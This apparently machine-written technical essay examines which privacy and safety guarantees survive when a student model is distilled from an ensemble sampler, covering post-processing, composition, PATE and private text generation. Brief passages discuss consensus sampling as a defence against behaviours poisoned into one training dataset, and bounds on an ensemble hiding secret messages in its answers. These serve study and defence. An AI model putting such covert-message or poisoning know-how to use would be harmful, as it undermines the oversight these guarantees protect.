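# Which formal guarantees survive when a student model is trained to imitate an ensemble sampler

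## Samplers, students and what post-processing means

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on answers from another model or a group of models, usually to save computation. A group may answer more accurately or more safely than any one of its members, but it needs several times as much computation per question, while a student that imitates it needs only as much as a single model. Some groups combine their members under a rule with a mathematical proof, for instance that the answers reveal little about any one person in the training data, or that a few corrupted members cannot make the group dangerous. These proofs are about the group, and how much of them holds for the student is a question in probability theory whose answer depends heavily on the kind of proof.

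### Models, samplers and transcripts

For this question, a language model is a probability distribution over answers. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible answer y a probability p(y | x), and these probabilities add up to 1. The model produces its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Whoever runs the model can draw an answer at random and can compute the probability of any given answer, including one from another source. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) requires only these two operations from the models it combines.

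An ensemble sampler combines several models when answering and returns one answer, or abstains if the models agree too little. Majority voting is an old example. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, apply it to long chains of reasoning. They train each model on a different random resample of the data and take a majority vote on every token. For a chain of 1,000 tokens and a confidence of 99%, their formula gives 18 models, so every token requires 18 model evaluations. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, train a separate model on each of several datasets. One of their rules gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A behavior learned from only one dataset is then unlikely to appear in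 the answer.

Both groups distil their samplers into a single model. Altabaa and colleagues prove that a model can replace the vote after training on the vote's answers to a further batch of prompts. The batch needs on the order of n log(nT) prompts, where n is the number of original examples and T is the length of a chain in tokens, and nobody has to write correct answers for them. Their guarantee for the student covers accuracy, and it assumes an idealised setting in which some model of the right class makes no mistakes. Narang and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the base model on their sampler's answers. It showed the behaviours they were tracking, wanted and unwanted, at nearly the same rates as the sampler, and it needed only one model evaluation per token. They measured only a few chosen behaviours, however, and proved no theorem about the student.

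A student can also learn from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, as in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), which give it far more information per prompt than a sampled answer does. A student trained on sampled answers receives from the sampler only the transcript, which is a list of N prompts and N answers.

A guarantee may concern the distribution of the sampler's reply to a single prompt, the joint distribution of all N replies in the transcript, or the student's answer to a new prompt, which need not resemble anything in the transcript. Users of the student see only the student's answers, but the main theorems about copying and safety concern a single reply from the sampler.

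Even for a single model with no student, it matters whether a guarantee covers the weights or only the outputs. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, point out that a network whose weights encode its entire training set may still satisfy their condition against copying, because the condition restricts only the outputs. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, concludes that someone with access to the weights might therefore still detect the memorised text.

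### Ratio bounds and differential privacy

Most of the guarantees in question share one form. Let P be the distribution of whatever the sampler releases, and let Q be a baseline, a distribution that people have some reason to regard as harmless. A ratio bound with factor c is the condition

P(E) ≤ c · Q(E) for every event E,

where an event is any set of outcomes. It suffices to check single outcomes, since summing P(y) ≤ c · Q(y) over all y in E gives the bound for E. If the baseline gives some disaster one chance in a billion and c is 8, then P gives it at most eight in a billion. If the baseline gives it one chance in eight, the bound is empty. A ratio bound is only ever as good as its baseline, and it is useful for events that are already rare there.

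Differential privacy is the best-known case. It goes back to 2006, when Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed adding carefully calibrated random noise to the answers that a database gives. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every event S,

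Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ = 0, this is a ratio bound with factor e^ε, and it holds in both directions because D and D′ are interchangeable. The slack δ allows for failure. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, suggests an ε of about 1 and a δ of at most one in a million.

A survey technique much older than the definition illustrates it. Each participant tosses a coin before answering an embarrassing yes-or-no question. If the coin lands tails, the participant answers truthfully. If it lands heads, the participant tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" according to the second toss. A participant whose true answer is "yes" reports "yes" with probability 3/4, and one whose true answer is "no" reports "yes" with probability 1/4. Either report is at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other,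 so the procedure is differentially private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1.

Near access-freeness, the condition of Vyas and colleagues, requires a model to be at most 2^k times as likely to give any answer to a prompt as a model trained without a given copyrighted work. R-robustness, the condition of Kalai and colleagues, requires the sampler's probability of an unsafe answer to be at most R times the average for the s safest models in the ensemble. They show that this is equivalent to requiring the sampler's probability of any answer to be at most R times the average for any s of the models. Both conditions set only upper limits, so the sampler may be much less likely than the baseline to copy a book. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) identifies this one-sidedness as one difference from differential privacy. It also points out that private training must keep the whole distribution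 over resulting models stable, which near access-freeness does not require.

### Three ways to measure the distance between distributions

The ratio bound is a demanding notion of closeness, and the literature uses two gentler ones beside it. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference |P(E) − Q(E)| over all events E. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) when one draws y from P. The maximum divergence is the largest value that the same logarithm takes at any outcome to which P gives positive probability. A ratio bound with factor c is exactly the condition that the maximum divergence is at most log c. In these terms, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes, differential privacy with δ = 0 caps the maximum divergence between the outputs on neighbouring datasets at ε. (Work on privacy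 uses natural logarithms and work on copying uses base 2, hence e^ε in one place and 2^k in the other.)

With only two outcomes, one bad and one fine, all three are easy to compute. The table uses base-2 logarithms, so the divergences are in bits.

| Bad outcome under P | Bad outcome under Q | Total variation | KL divergence | Maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.58 (factor 3) |
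| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0085 | 9.97 (factor 1,000) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 | infinite | infinite |

The top row comes from the coin-tossing survey, and every measure shows a large difference there. In the middle row, the bad outcome has become a thousand times more likely, yet total variation and KL divergence are both tiny. Steinke objects to using these two measures to define privacy because they are not sensitive enough to improbable bad events, so a threshold strict enough to rule out bad procedures also rules out good ones. The bottom row shows the opposite problem. The maximum divergence is infinite if an outcome that is impossible under the baseline can occur, however rarely. Differential privacy with slack is a compromise between the two, and it allows the bottom row once δ reaches 0.001.

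### Post-processing

Post-processing is any further computation on a released output that does not touch the protected data or the original models again. The theorem about it is that a ratio bound survives. Take P and Q with factor c and slack δ, let f be any function of the outcome y, and let S be any event among the values of f. Write T for the preimage of S, the set of all y with f(y) in S. Then

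P(f(y) ∈ S) = P(T) ≤ c · Q(T) + δ = c · Q(f(y) ∈ S) + δ.

This proves the claim because any event about f(y) is also an event about y, and the bound already covers every event about y. If f uses random numbers, as neural network training does, one can fix them, apply the argument and then average over them. The corresponding result for divergences is the data-processing inequality, which states that applying a function to the outcome never increases the divergence. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves it for Rényi divergences of every order from zero to infinity, including KL divergence (order 1) and maximum divergence (order infinity). For total variation, the preimage argument works without changes.

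Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, applies the post-processing theorem to models produced by differentially private training. Whatever a user does with the model, over any number of prompts and with any outside knowledge, satisfies the original privacy bound. The only condition is that f must be the same function under D and D′. If f looked at the dataset again, it would differ between the two, and the middle step of the proof would fail.

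The proof does not depend on privacy, however. Near access-freeness survives for the same reason when a fixed function is applied to one answer. Vyas and colleagues use this in an experiment with an image model that removes noise in many steps. They can directly bound the probability of the whole sequence of steps, with k just under 501 bits. The final image is a function of the sequence, so the same bound holds for the image. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about hidden messages. Suppose a decoder f turns answers into strings of bits, and each of s safe models has probability at most r of producing an answer that happens to decode to some secret m. Let the unsafe set U be all the answers that f decodes to m. R-robustness applies to every set, so the sampler transmits the secret with probability at most R · r.

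It would be wrong, then, to say without qualification that near access-freeness and R-robustness are not closed under post-processing. For a fixed function of one answer they are. (Survival may be worth little. Let f append a copyrighted poem to whatever it receives: the inequality still holds, but only because the baseline now copies the poem every time as well.)

This result does not cover distillation, for two reasons. First, the student is a function of N answers, so its training could preserve a bound on the whole transcript, but a bound on one answer does not by itself provide that. Second, near access-freeness compares the sampler's and the baseline's answers to a new prompt x′, while the student's answer to x′ comes from a new distribution that is not part of that comparison.

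A guarantee on the transcript still extends to the student's answer by post-processing, because training the student and then prompting it is a randomised function of the transcript. But the guarantee now compares the student with one whose teacher was the baseline. This is the right comparison for differential privacy, where the other student is the one that would have emerged had one record been different. It is less clearly right for a safety guarantee, since a student of safe teachers is not by definition safe. In every case, the factor in the guarantee is the one for the whole transcript.

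### Composition

Composition is the way in which a guarantee for one answer weakens when a sampler releases many. Suppose that each of N independent answers satisfies a ratio bound with factor c. The probability of a particular list of answers is a product of N terms, each at most c times its counterpart under the baseline, so

P(y₁) · P(y₂) · … · P(y_N) ≤ c^N · Q(y₁) · Q(y₂) · … · Q(y_N).

Summing over lists of answers gives the factor c^N for every joint event, meaning any event that may depend on all N answers. The prompts may differ, and each may depend on earlier answers, as long as the factor c holds at every step given what came before. In differential privacy, the factor per answer is e^ε, so the factor for N answers is e^(Nε).

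The simplest case of a construction by Cohen shows that a better proof could not remove the exponent. Suppose a model returns the j-th bit of its training data on prompt j, and take a fair coin as the baseline. Each answer is a single bit, which is unobjectionable on its own, and is at most twice as likely as under the coin. So c = 2, which is near access-freeness with k = 1. But a user who asks for all L bits receives the training data word for word. L tosses of the coin would match it with probability 2^(−L), so the ratio is 2^L, exactly what composition allows.

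Steinke gives a similar example for privacy, where a database publishes N counts with random noise added to each. To keep the total at a fixed ε, the noise on every count must have a standard deviation of √2 · N/ε. With ε = 1, that is about 1.4 for a single count but about 1,400 for each of a thousand. The simple rule is also exact here, but the worst ratio occurs only when all N noise terms are positive, which has probability 2^(−N). Allowing a small slack δ for such rare outputs gives better bounds, which practical privacy accounting depends on.

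The guarantee is much more useful for events of the form "at least one answer is bad" than for joint events. If the baseline produces an answer in a fixed set U of unsafe answers with probability at most r on each prompt, the sampler does so with probability at most c · r per prompt. Summing over N prompts, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is at most N · c · r, whether or not the answers are independent. With r at one in a billion, c = 8 and N = 100,000, this chance is at most 0.0008. For joint events, the same figures give a factor of 8^100,000, which has more than 90,000 digits and is too large for the bound to exclude anything of interest.

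The two results are compatible because "some answer lies in U" is a union of N events, each about a single answer, so its probability is at most the sum of theirs. "The answers together spell out the training data" is not such a union. This is a problem for distillation. The bound that grows in proportion to N can show that a transcript probably contains no answer in U, but the student is trained on all the answers together, and its later behaviour may depend on patterns that don't appear in any single answer. An event about the student is therefore a joint event about the transcript, and without further assumptions the exponential bound applies to it.

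How much a sampler's proof guarantees about its student therefore depends on three things. The first is the baseline, which may be the same procedure run on a neighbouring dataset or a separate model that somebody has declared safe. The second is the object being compared, which may be one answer, the transcript, or the student's answer to a new prompt. The third is whether the sampler compensates for giving N answers, either by adding more noise to each one or by stopping once a fixed budget is used up. If it does neither, the bound on the transcript becomes too loose to protect the people the guarantee was meant for.

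## A student of a noisy vote: Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) is a method for training a classifier on sensitive records, and it has included a student from the start. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for tasks such as reading handwritten digits, where every answer is one of a few fixed labels. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) improved its voting rules and tested it on a larger task. PATE adds noise to every answer and stops after a limited number of them, so its privacy bound covers all the answers together. By post-processing, that bound also applies to the student, whatever learning method it uses.

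### From private records to a student

The owner of the records divides them into disjoint shards and trains one classifier, a teacher, on each shard. The owner keeps the teachers secret because they have no privacy protection of their own and may memorise their records. For each input drawn from a public, unlabelled collection, every teacher votes for one label. An aggregator counts the votes, adds random noise to each count and releases only the label with the highest noisy count. The student trains on these inputs and the released labels, and the owner publishes the student.

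Papernot and colleagues give two reasons not to let the ensemble answer users directly. Every answer weakens the privacy guarantee, so the ensemble could answer only a limited number of questions. The teachers' weights may also retain details of the training data, which anyone who obtained the weights could extract. Training a student avoids both problems, and *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) points out that the owner can discard the teachers once the student is ready.

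The privacy proof relies on each record being in only one shard, so that changing a record can affect only one teacher. At worst, that teacher switches its vote, lowering one count by 1 and raising another by 1. The proof assumes nothing else about the teacher, so it also holds when a whole shard is replaced. An owner who puts all of a person's records in the same shard therefore protects the person as strongly as a single record, as long as changing those records does not move anyone else's to a different shard. Some later variants deliberately relax the one-shard rule. According to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), one of them copies records with a looser privacy requirement to several teachers, so such a record can change several votes.

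Without noise, a single teacher can change the result of the vote. Suppose 125 of 250 teachers choose one label, 124 choose another and one chooses a third. If one teacher switches from the first label to the second, the second wins. The first label's probability of being returned falls from 1 to 0, which no finite ε allows.

### One query in numbers

Suppose 250 teachers, each trained on different patients' records, classify a public photograph of a mole as benign, suspicious or malignant. The votes are 200, 30 and 20. The aggregator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 40 to each count. The table shows one possible draw of the noise, and the result with the same noise if one record were different and its teacher voted "suspicious" instead of "benign".

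| Label | Votes | Noise | Noisy count | Votes with one record changed | Noisy count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 200 | −35 | 165 | 199 | 164 |
| Suspicious | 30 | +22 | 52 | 31 | 53 |
| Malignant | 20 | +51 | 71 | 20 | 71 |

The aggregator releases "benign" in both cases. To see how often the noise produces some other label, let n* be the winner's count and nᵢ the count of another label. The probability that the noise lifts label i above the winner is

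½ · erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ),

where erfc is the complementary error function, a standard measure of the tail of the bell curve. Adding these probabilities over the losing labels gives an upper bound q on the chance of any label but the winner. Here q is 0.13% plus 0.07%, or about 0.21% before rounding. With the changed record it is 0.23%. An observer who sees the label "benign" has learned almost nothing about which of the two datasets the teachers used.

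For a second photograph, the teachers' votes split 110, 90 and 50. Now q is 51%, and the output label depends partly on how a few teachers voted.

Papernot and colleagues measure the cost of a label by the Rényi divergence of order λ between the label's distributions P and Q on neighbouring datasets:

D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · log E[(P(y)/Q(y))^λ], with y drawn from Q.

Releasing one count with Gaussian noise has a privacy loss of λ/(2σ²) when the count can change by 1. A switched vote changes two counts, so the privacy loss per label is at most λ/σ², whatever the votes are. With σ = 40 and λ = 15, that is 0.0094. The 2018 paper also proves a bound that uses the actual votes and tends to zero as q does. For the first photograph, this bound is 0.00096, about a tenth of the general one. For the second, q is too large for the theorem to apply, so the bound remains 0.0094.

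Privacy losses of the same order λ add up over many labels. Adding ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1) converts the total into an ordinary ε. With δ at one in 100,000, a thousand labels as clear as the first have a total loss of 0.96, and the conversion adds 0.82, so ε is about 1.8. For a thousand labels as divided as the second, ε is about 6.0, even at the order that minimizes it (about 5). These values of ε correspond to ratio bounds of about 6 and 400.

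### Why the cost stops rising

Each label the aggregator releases adds to the total privacy loss. After the last label, nothing done to the student uses the private records, so the total stops growing. Users can query the student any number of times and can also inspect its weights, which would not be safe under a guarantee that covered only outputs. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) calls protection of the answers private prediction and protection of the model private learning, and describes the student as the step that converts the first into the second.

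For the same noise and the same student, the total ε depends heavily on the accounting method. The original version used Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, with a scale of 20. The theorem in Papernot and colleagues' first paper then gives an ε of 0.1 per label (the experimental section gives 0.05). Adding 0.1 for each of a student's 1,000 labels gives a total ε of 100. A sharper composition theorem, with δ at one in a million, reduces this to about 26, and taking the teachers' agreement into account reduces it to 8.19.

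The proof does not require the student to resemble the sampler. A student that learned nothing from its labels would have the same guarantee, and so would one that outperformed its teachers, as the students did in the 2016 experiments. On handwritten test digits, single teachers were correct 83.9% of the time, the noisy vote 93.2% and the student 98.0%. The student had only 100 labels from the vote, but it also learned from the unlabelled images in a pool of 9,000 public images. This semi-supervised learning helps privacy because training on unlabelled public images adds no privacy loss.

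### Answering only some questions

Since divided votes are expensive and also more likely to be wrong, an aggregator does well to skip them. The choice of questions depends on the private votes, however, so it needs noise too. The Confident-GNMax aggregator of Papernot and colleagues works in two stages:

1. It adds Gaussian noise with a large standard deviation σ₁ to the winner's count and compares the result with a threshold T. If the result is below T, the aggregator abstains and the student discards the input.
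2. Otherwise it adds fresh noise with a smaller standard deviation σ₂ to every count and releases the label with the highest noisy count.

The threshold check adds to the privacy loss on every question, including those that end in abstention, but the label adds to it only when the aggregator releases one. The check adds little because one record changes the highest vote count by at most 1 and σ₁ is large. With σ₁ = 150 and λ = 15, it adds 0.00033, about a third of what the clear label in the example adds. Such heavy noise also makes the check a rough filter. With T = 200, the clear photograph passes half the time and the divided one 27% of the time.

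The Interactive-GNMax aggregator also avoids releasing labels that the student can already predict. The student first gives its own probability for each label. The aggregator multiplies these probabilities by the number of teachers to get expected vote counts, and subtracts them from the actual votes. If the largest difference, plus noise, reaches the threshold, the teachers and the student disagree enough to justify the privacy loss of a label, and the aggregator releases one as before. If it doesn't, and the student is confident, the student trains on its own prediction. Otherwise the aggregator returns nothing. Using the student's predictions adds no privacy loss, because everything the student has learned so far came from labels whose privacy loss was already counted.

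The 2018 version also replaced Laplace noise with Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise has thinner tails, so a losing label is less likely to overtake the winner, which matters more as the number of labels grows. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) tested a wider family of noise distributions on PATE and found that Gaussian noise was close to the best for releasing the true winner.

### Results in 2016 and 2018

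Both papers used MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and Adult (census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year), with 250 teachers for each. The 2018 paper added Glyph, a set of 65 million images of 150 printed symbols, and used 5,000 teachers for it. At least a tenth of the Glyph images have wrong labels. In the table, "non-private" is the accuracy of a model trained directly on the private data.

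| Dataset | Aggregator | Labels released | ε | δ | Student | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Laplace | 100 | 2.04 | 10⁻⁵ | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Confident | 286 | 1.97 | 10⁻⁵ | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 1,000 | 8.19 | 10⁻⁶ | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident | 3,098 | 4.96 | 10⁻⁶ | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult | Laplace | 500 | 2.66 | 10⁻⁵ | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult | Confident | 524 | 1.90 | 10⁻⁵ | 83.7% | 85.0% |
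| Glyph | Laplace | 4,000 | 4.3 | 10⁻⁸ | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident | 10,762 | 2.03 | 10⁻⁸ | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive | 4,341 | 0.837 | 10⁻⁸ | 73.2% | 82.2% |

On every dataset, the Confident aggregator released more labels than the Laplace vote for a smaller ε, and its student was more accurate. Because ε is an exponent, the gains in privacy are larger than they look. For the SVHN student, the ratio bound is about 3,600 with the Laplace vote, which is a weak guarantee, and about 140 with the Confident aggregator. Only the interactive Glyph student, with a bound of 2.3, meets Steinke's suggestion of an ε of about 1.

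More labels do not always improve accuracy much. When Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST student on 1,000 labels instead of 100, ε rose from 2.04 to 8.03 and accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.1%, a difference of one image in a test set of 1,000. But on SVHN, increasing the number of labels from 500 to 1,000 raised accuracy from 82.7% to 90.7%.

The gap to the non-private model is widest on Glyph, at seven to nine points for the 2018 aggregators. The 2018 paper suggests that this is because it takes many queries to find enough examples of rare symbols, and because teachers disagree about mislabelled or unusual images, so labelling them uses more of the privacy budget. Open-ended text is harder still, since many different answers may be good and the teachers agree less often, as *Hot PATE* notes.

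### Recent uses

The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* reports that private models in medicine are usually trained by adding noise to each training step. It describes PATE as one of several alternatives when a strict privacy budget makes noisy training unstable or hospitals cannot pool their data. *PATE-TabTransGAN* (2026) uses noisy votes to train a generator of synthetic tables. Its student learns to tell real rows from generated ones, and training continues until the accumulated ε reaches a preset target.

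*TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) compares a student with an ensemble that spends privacy budget on every answer. It uses a pretrained model that predicts the label of a table row from example rows in its input, without further training. If the examples are private records, the predictions leak information about them. On a German credit dataset, an attacker could identify 10.9% of the private rows while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. TabPATE gives each copy of the model a different shard of the private rows as examples, and the copies vote on the labels of synthetic rows under the Confident aggregator. The student is a fresh copy that uses the released rows and labels as its examples. The same attack on the student did little better than chance, even at ε = 10.

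The comparison ensemble used the same kind of noisy vote to answer users directly, so its privacy budget had to cover every question. Over five datasets at ε = 10, it averaged 61.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50% and the unprotected model scores 76.7%. Wahdany and colleagues report an average of 71.2% for TabPATE, but their figures for the individual datasets average only about 64%. The student scores higher either way, though the margin may be as small as three points. At ε = 1, the two scored 55.6% and 52.6%, not far from guessing. The failed attack is useful evidence at ε = 10, because the theorem alone allows a ratio of about 22,000.

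### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the records that trained the teachers. The student may memorise its public inputs word for word, so Papernot and colleagues require that they contain nothing sensitive. TabPATE can avoid this problem by generating its inputs from the possible range of each column, which uses none of the privacy budget. If it first estimates averages and spreads from the private rows to make the inputs more realistic, those estimates use part of the same budget.

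If the owner later fine-tunes the student on a second set of private records, the noise in the votes does not protect those records. The teachers' records remain protected as long as none of them appears in the second set. If the student starts from a pretrained language model, the teachers' records must also be absent from the pretraining data, because the model may otherwise have memorised them before the first vote.

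The differential privacy guarantee also does not cover the people whom the ensemble classifies. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) shows that someone who can query the ensemble repeatedly can estimate its vote counts from the variation in the noisy answers. The counts can reveal traits of the person being classified that the label does not. This does not violate differential privacy, because that person's data was never in the training set. Publishing only the student prevents this attack, because its users cannot access the ensemble's votes.

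When the accounting uses the teachers' agreement, ε depends on the private votes, so publishing it reveals something about them. The first paper reports ε without protecting against this. The 2018 paper shows how to release ε privately by adding noise scaled to its smooth sensitivity, which measures how much ε could change if a few records changed and gives less weight to more distant datasets. For the MNIST student, the expected ε before this step is 2.00, and the published estimate has a fixed part of 2.52 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.385. For the interactive Glyph student, 0.837 becomes 1.00 ± 0.08. Papernot and colleagues call these figures somewhat optimistic because they chose some of the settings with full access to the data.

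Privacy also doesn't guarantee correct labels, since a student that calls every mole benign can be perfectly private. Theorems about accuracy need further assumptions. For example, the accuracy theorems in *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (2020) use the Tsybakov noise condition, which limits how often the best label is only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

Differential privacy also doesn't keep a harmful pattern out of the student if the pattern runs through the whole dataset, because it is still there when one record changes. If every hospital has recorded the same mistaken diagnosis, all 250 teachers may repeat it. The aggregator then releases the mistake with near certainty and adds almost nothing to the privacy loss, because the calculated loss is smaller when the teachers agree, whether or not they are right.

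The bound limits what one malicious record can do. If ε is 2 for every pair of neighbouring datasets, an attacker who alters one record can make any given behaviour of the student at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely, apart from the slack δ. But the exponent grows with the number of altered records. For ten records in ten different shards, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too large to rule out any behaviour the attacker might want.

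## A student of private predictions: privacy added at answering time

A student can inherit a privacy guarantee even when the original models were trained without one. PATE, for example, adds noise only when its teachers vote. It is an instance of private prediction, in which each answer is differentially private with respect to the training data although the model behind it is not. Private prediction now also works for free text, with language models in place of classifiers. A student inherits the guarantee there too, because the guarantee compares two datasets and, once the owner has accounted for composition, covers the whole transcript of answers.

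### One answer and the whole exchange

Dwork and Feldman (2018) give two definitions in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*. A prediction algorithm M takes a dataset D and a question x and returns one answer. It gives (ε, δ)-differentially private predictions if, for every x, the answer M(D, x) is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to D. The stronger definition applies to an interface that answers many questions. It requires the complete list of questions and answers to be (ε, δ)-differentially private no matter how someone chooses the questions, even if they choose each one after reading the earlier answers.

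The stronger definition, which covers the whole transcript of queries and answers, applies directly to distillation. The distillation procedure is the program that collects the transcript, so the student has the same ε and δ by post-processing. The weaker definition, which covers a single answer, is not enough by itself because the privacy losses of the separate answers add up.

### Sampling text from private records

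Suppose a hospital wants to train a student on realistic patient letters. It could put a real letter into a language model's prompt and ask for a similar one, but the answer might repeat the patient's details. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, combine many such prompts instead. Their ensemble is a single language model running on a batch of s prompts, each with a different private record. It writes a text one token at a time:

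1. For each prompt, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.
2. The algorithm shifts each prompt's logits so that the highest equals c, and raises any logit below −c to −c. This step is called clipping.
3. It averages the clipped logits over the batch and gives each token a probability proportional to e^(average logit/τ). The temperature τ controls how even the probabilities are.
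4. It draws one token at random and appends it to all s prompts.

The privacy comes from the random draw of each token, with no noise added to the logits. The draw is an instance of the exponential mechanism, a standard method that chooses an option with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. Removing one record changes each average logit by at most c/s. With c = 10, s = 250 and τ = 2, values that gave Amin and colleagues good text, the exponent in step 3 changes by at most 10/(250 · 2) = 0.02. Each token's weight and the sum of the weights then each change by a factor of at most e^0.02, so a token's probability changes by a factor of at most e^0.04, or about 4%.

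The proof depends on both the clipping and the random draw. Without clipping, one record with an extreme logit could change a token's probability by any factor. If the algorithm always took the most likely token, a single record could change the output when two tokens were nearly tied, as in a vote without noise.

Adding Gaussian noise to every token's probability would also work in principle, but the noise would ruin the text. For the same privacy loss, its standard deviation would have to be about 0.2, and the model in these experiments has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Even if the model predicted the same token with certainty for every prompt in the batch, some other token would have the highest value after noise was added about 15% of the time. Fewer than one in a hundred passages of 30 tokens would contain no such errors.

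### Paying for thousands of texts

The accounting resembles that for PATE. Each private token adds ½ · (c/(sτ))² to a running total ρ, which is 0.0002 with the settings above. The total converts to

ε = ρ + √(4ρ · ln(1/δ)).

With δ at one in a million, ε is about 1.1 for 100 tokens, 3.5 for 1,000 and 8.4 for 5,000. Simple composition would give 4, 40 and 200.

A thousand tokens make only a few short texts, so the algorithm divides the private records into disjoint batches and writes separate texts from each. A record can affect only the texts from its own batch, so ε for the whole collection is the same as for one batch (parallel composition). For example, 120,000 news items make 480 batches of 250. At 1,000 tokens per batch, they yield 480,000 tokens with an ε of 3.5. If all those tokens came from the same 250 records, ε would be about 169.

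Many tokens, such as closing brackets, are predictable without private data. The algorithm therefore also runs the model on a public prompt that contains no record. It makes a noisy comparison of the public and private distributions, and when they are close it draws the token from the public one. The check adds to the privacy loss only when it leads to a private token. In a test on film records with a fixed format, at ε = 1, using public tokens raised the number of records produced from 94 to 893 and the share with the right format from 74% to 93%.

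Two details of the experiments weaken the reported guarantee. The proof assumes that a record's batch depends only on the record itself, for instance through a hash function, but the code shuffled the records into batches of fixed size. Amin and colleagues also chose some settings by testing classifiers on a tenth of the private training data, and their ε does not include the privacy loss from that choice.

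The meaning of ε also depends on what counts as one record. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that most work on private text protects single examples, and an example may be a whole article or one paragraph of it. Someone who wrote 20 of the examples therefore has a much weaker guarantee. The guarantee in Amin and colleagues' system covers adding or removing a record. If it covered replacing one record with another, as PATE's does, ε could be twice as large.

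### What students learn from the text

Earlier private prediction methods produced fewer than ten examples at reasonable privacy levels. Amin and colleagues produced between 2,500 and 200,000, depending on the dataset and ε. One of their students was a version of GPT-3 that sorted news items into four topics after receiving 64 synthetic examples in its prompt. At ε = 1, it was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% with 64 real examples, 75.3% with four, and 24.8% with none.

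Thousands of examples are enough to fine-tune a separate classifier. In *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025) reran the 2024 method with a newer language model and trained BERT, a small text classifier, on the output. They then improved the method by replacing the chat version of the language model with the plain pretrained version and putting two records in each prompt. They also grouped similar records into the same batch, because an average over unlike records tends to resemble none of them. The groups came from public Wikipedia text, and adjusting them to the private data used an ε of only 0.1. The table gives BERT's accuracy on real test data at a total ε of 3.

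| Private dataset | Trained on real data | 2024 method | New model and prompt | Grouping added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.8% | 70.1% | 83.3% | 84.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.5% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| New York Times topics | 91.9% | 66.8% | 78.2% | 78.8% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the new model and prompt. Grouping helped accuracy less than it helped MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely one collection of texts resembles another. On AG News, the 2024 method had a MAUVE score of 0.14. The new model and prompt raised this to 0.62, and grouping raised it further to 0.69. Real texts scored 0.87.

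The 2025 paper also replaces the average of the logits with their median, which one record can hardly move when the prompts agree. On AG News, BERT then reached 86.0% with a reported ε of about 1.3. This ε is not comparable with the others, however, because it depends on the private data and on the text that the algorithm happened to produce. Write it as ε(D, X) for a transcript X. For an event about the student, let T be the set of transcripts that would lead to it if one fixes the random numbers used in training. The post-processing argument then gives

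P(T) ≤ e^m · Q(T), where m is the largest ε(D, X) of any X in T.

The student's bound therefore depends on the worst transcript in T, even though the value for the actual transcript may be much smaller. A guarantee that holds before the algorithm runs does not have this problem.

*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) keeps the ordinary kind of guarantee and reduces the computation. Most of the information in a private logit is general knowledge of language, which is also in the logit from the public prompt, so the method clips only the difference between the two. A clipping range of about 1 is enough, compared with about 8 for the 2024 method, so a batch can be roughly eight times smaller for the same privacy loss. The method also excludes tokens that are very unlikely given the public prompt. Using the private logits to exclude tokens would violate differential privacy, because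 changing one record could make a possible token impossible.

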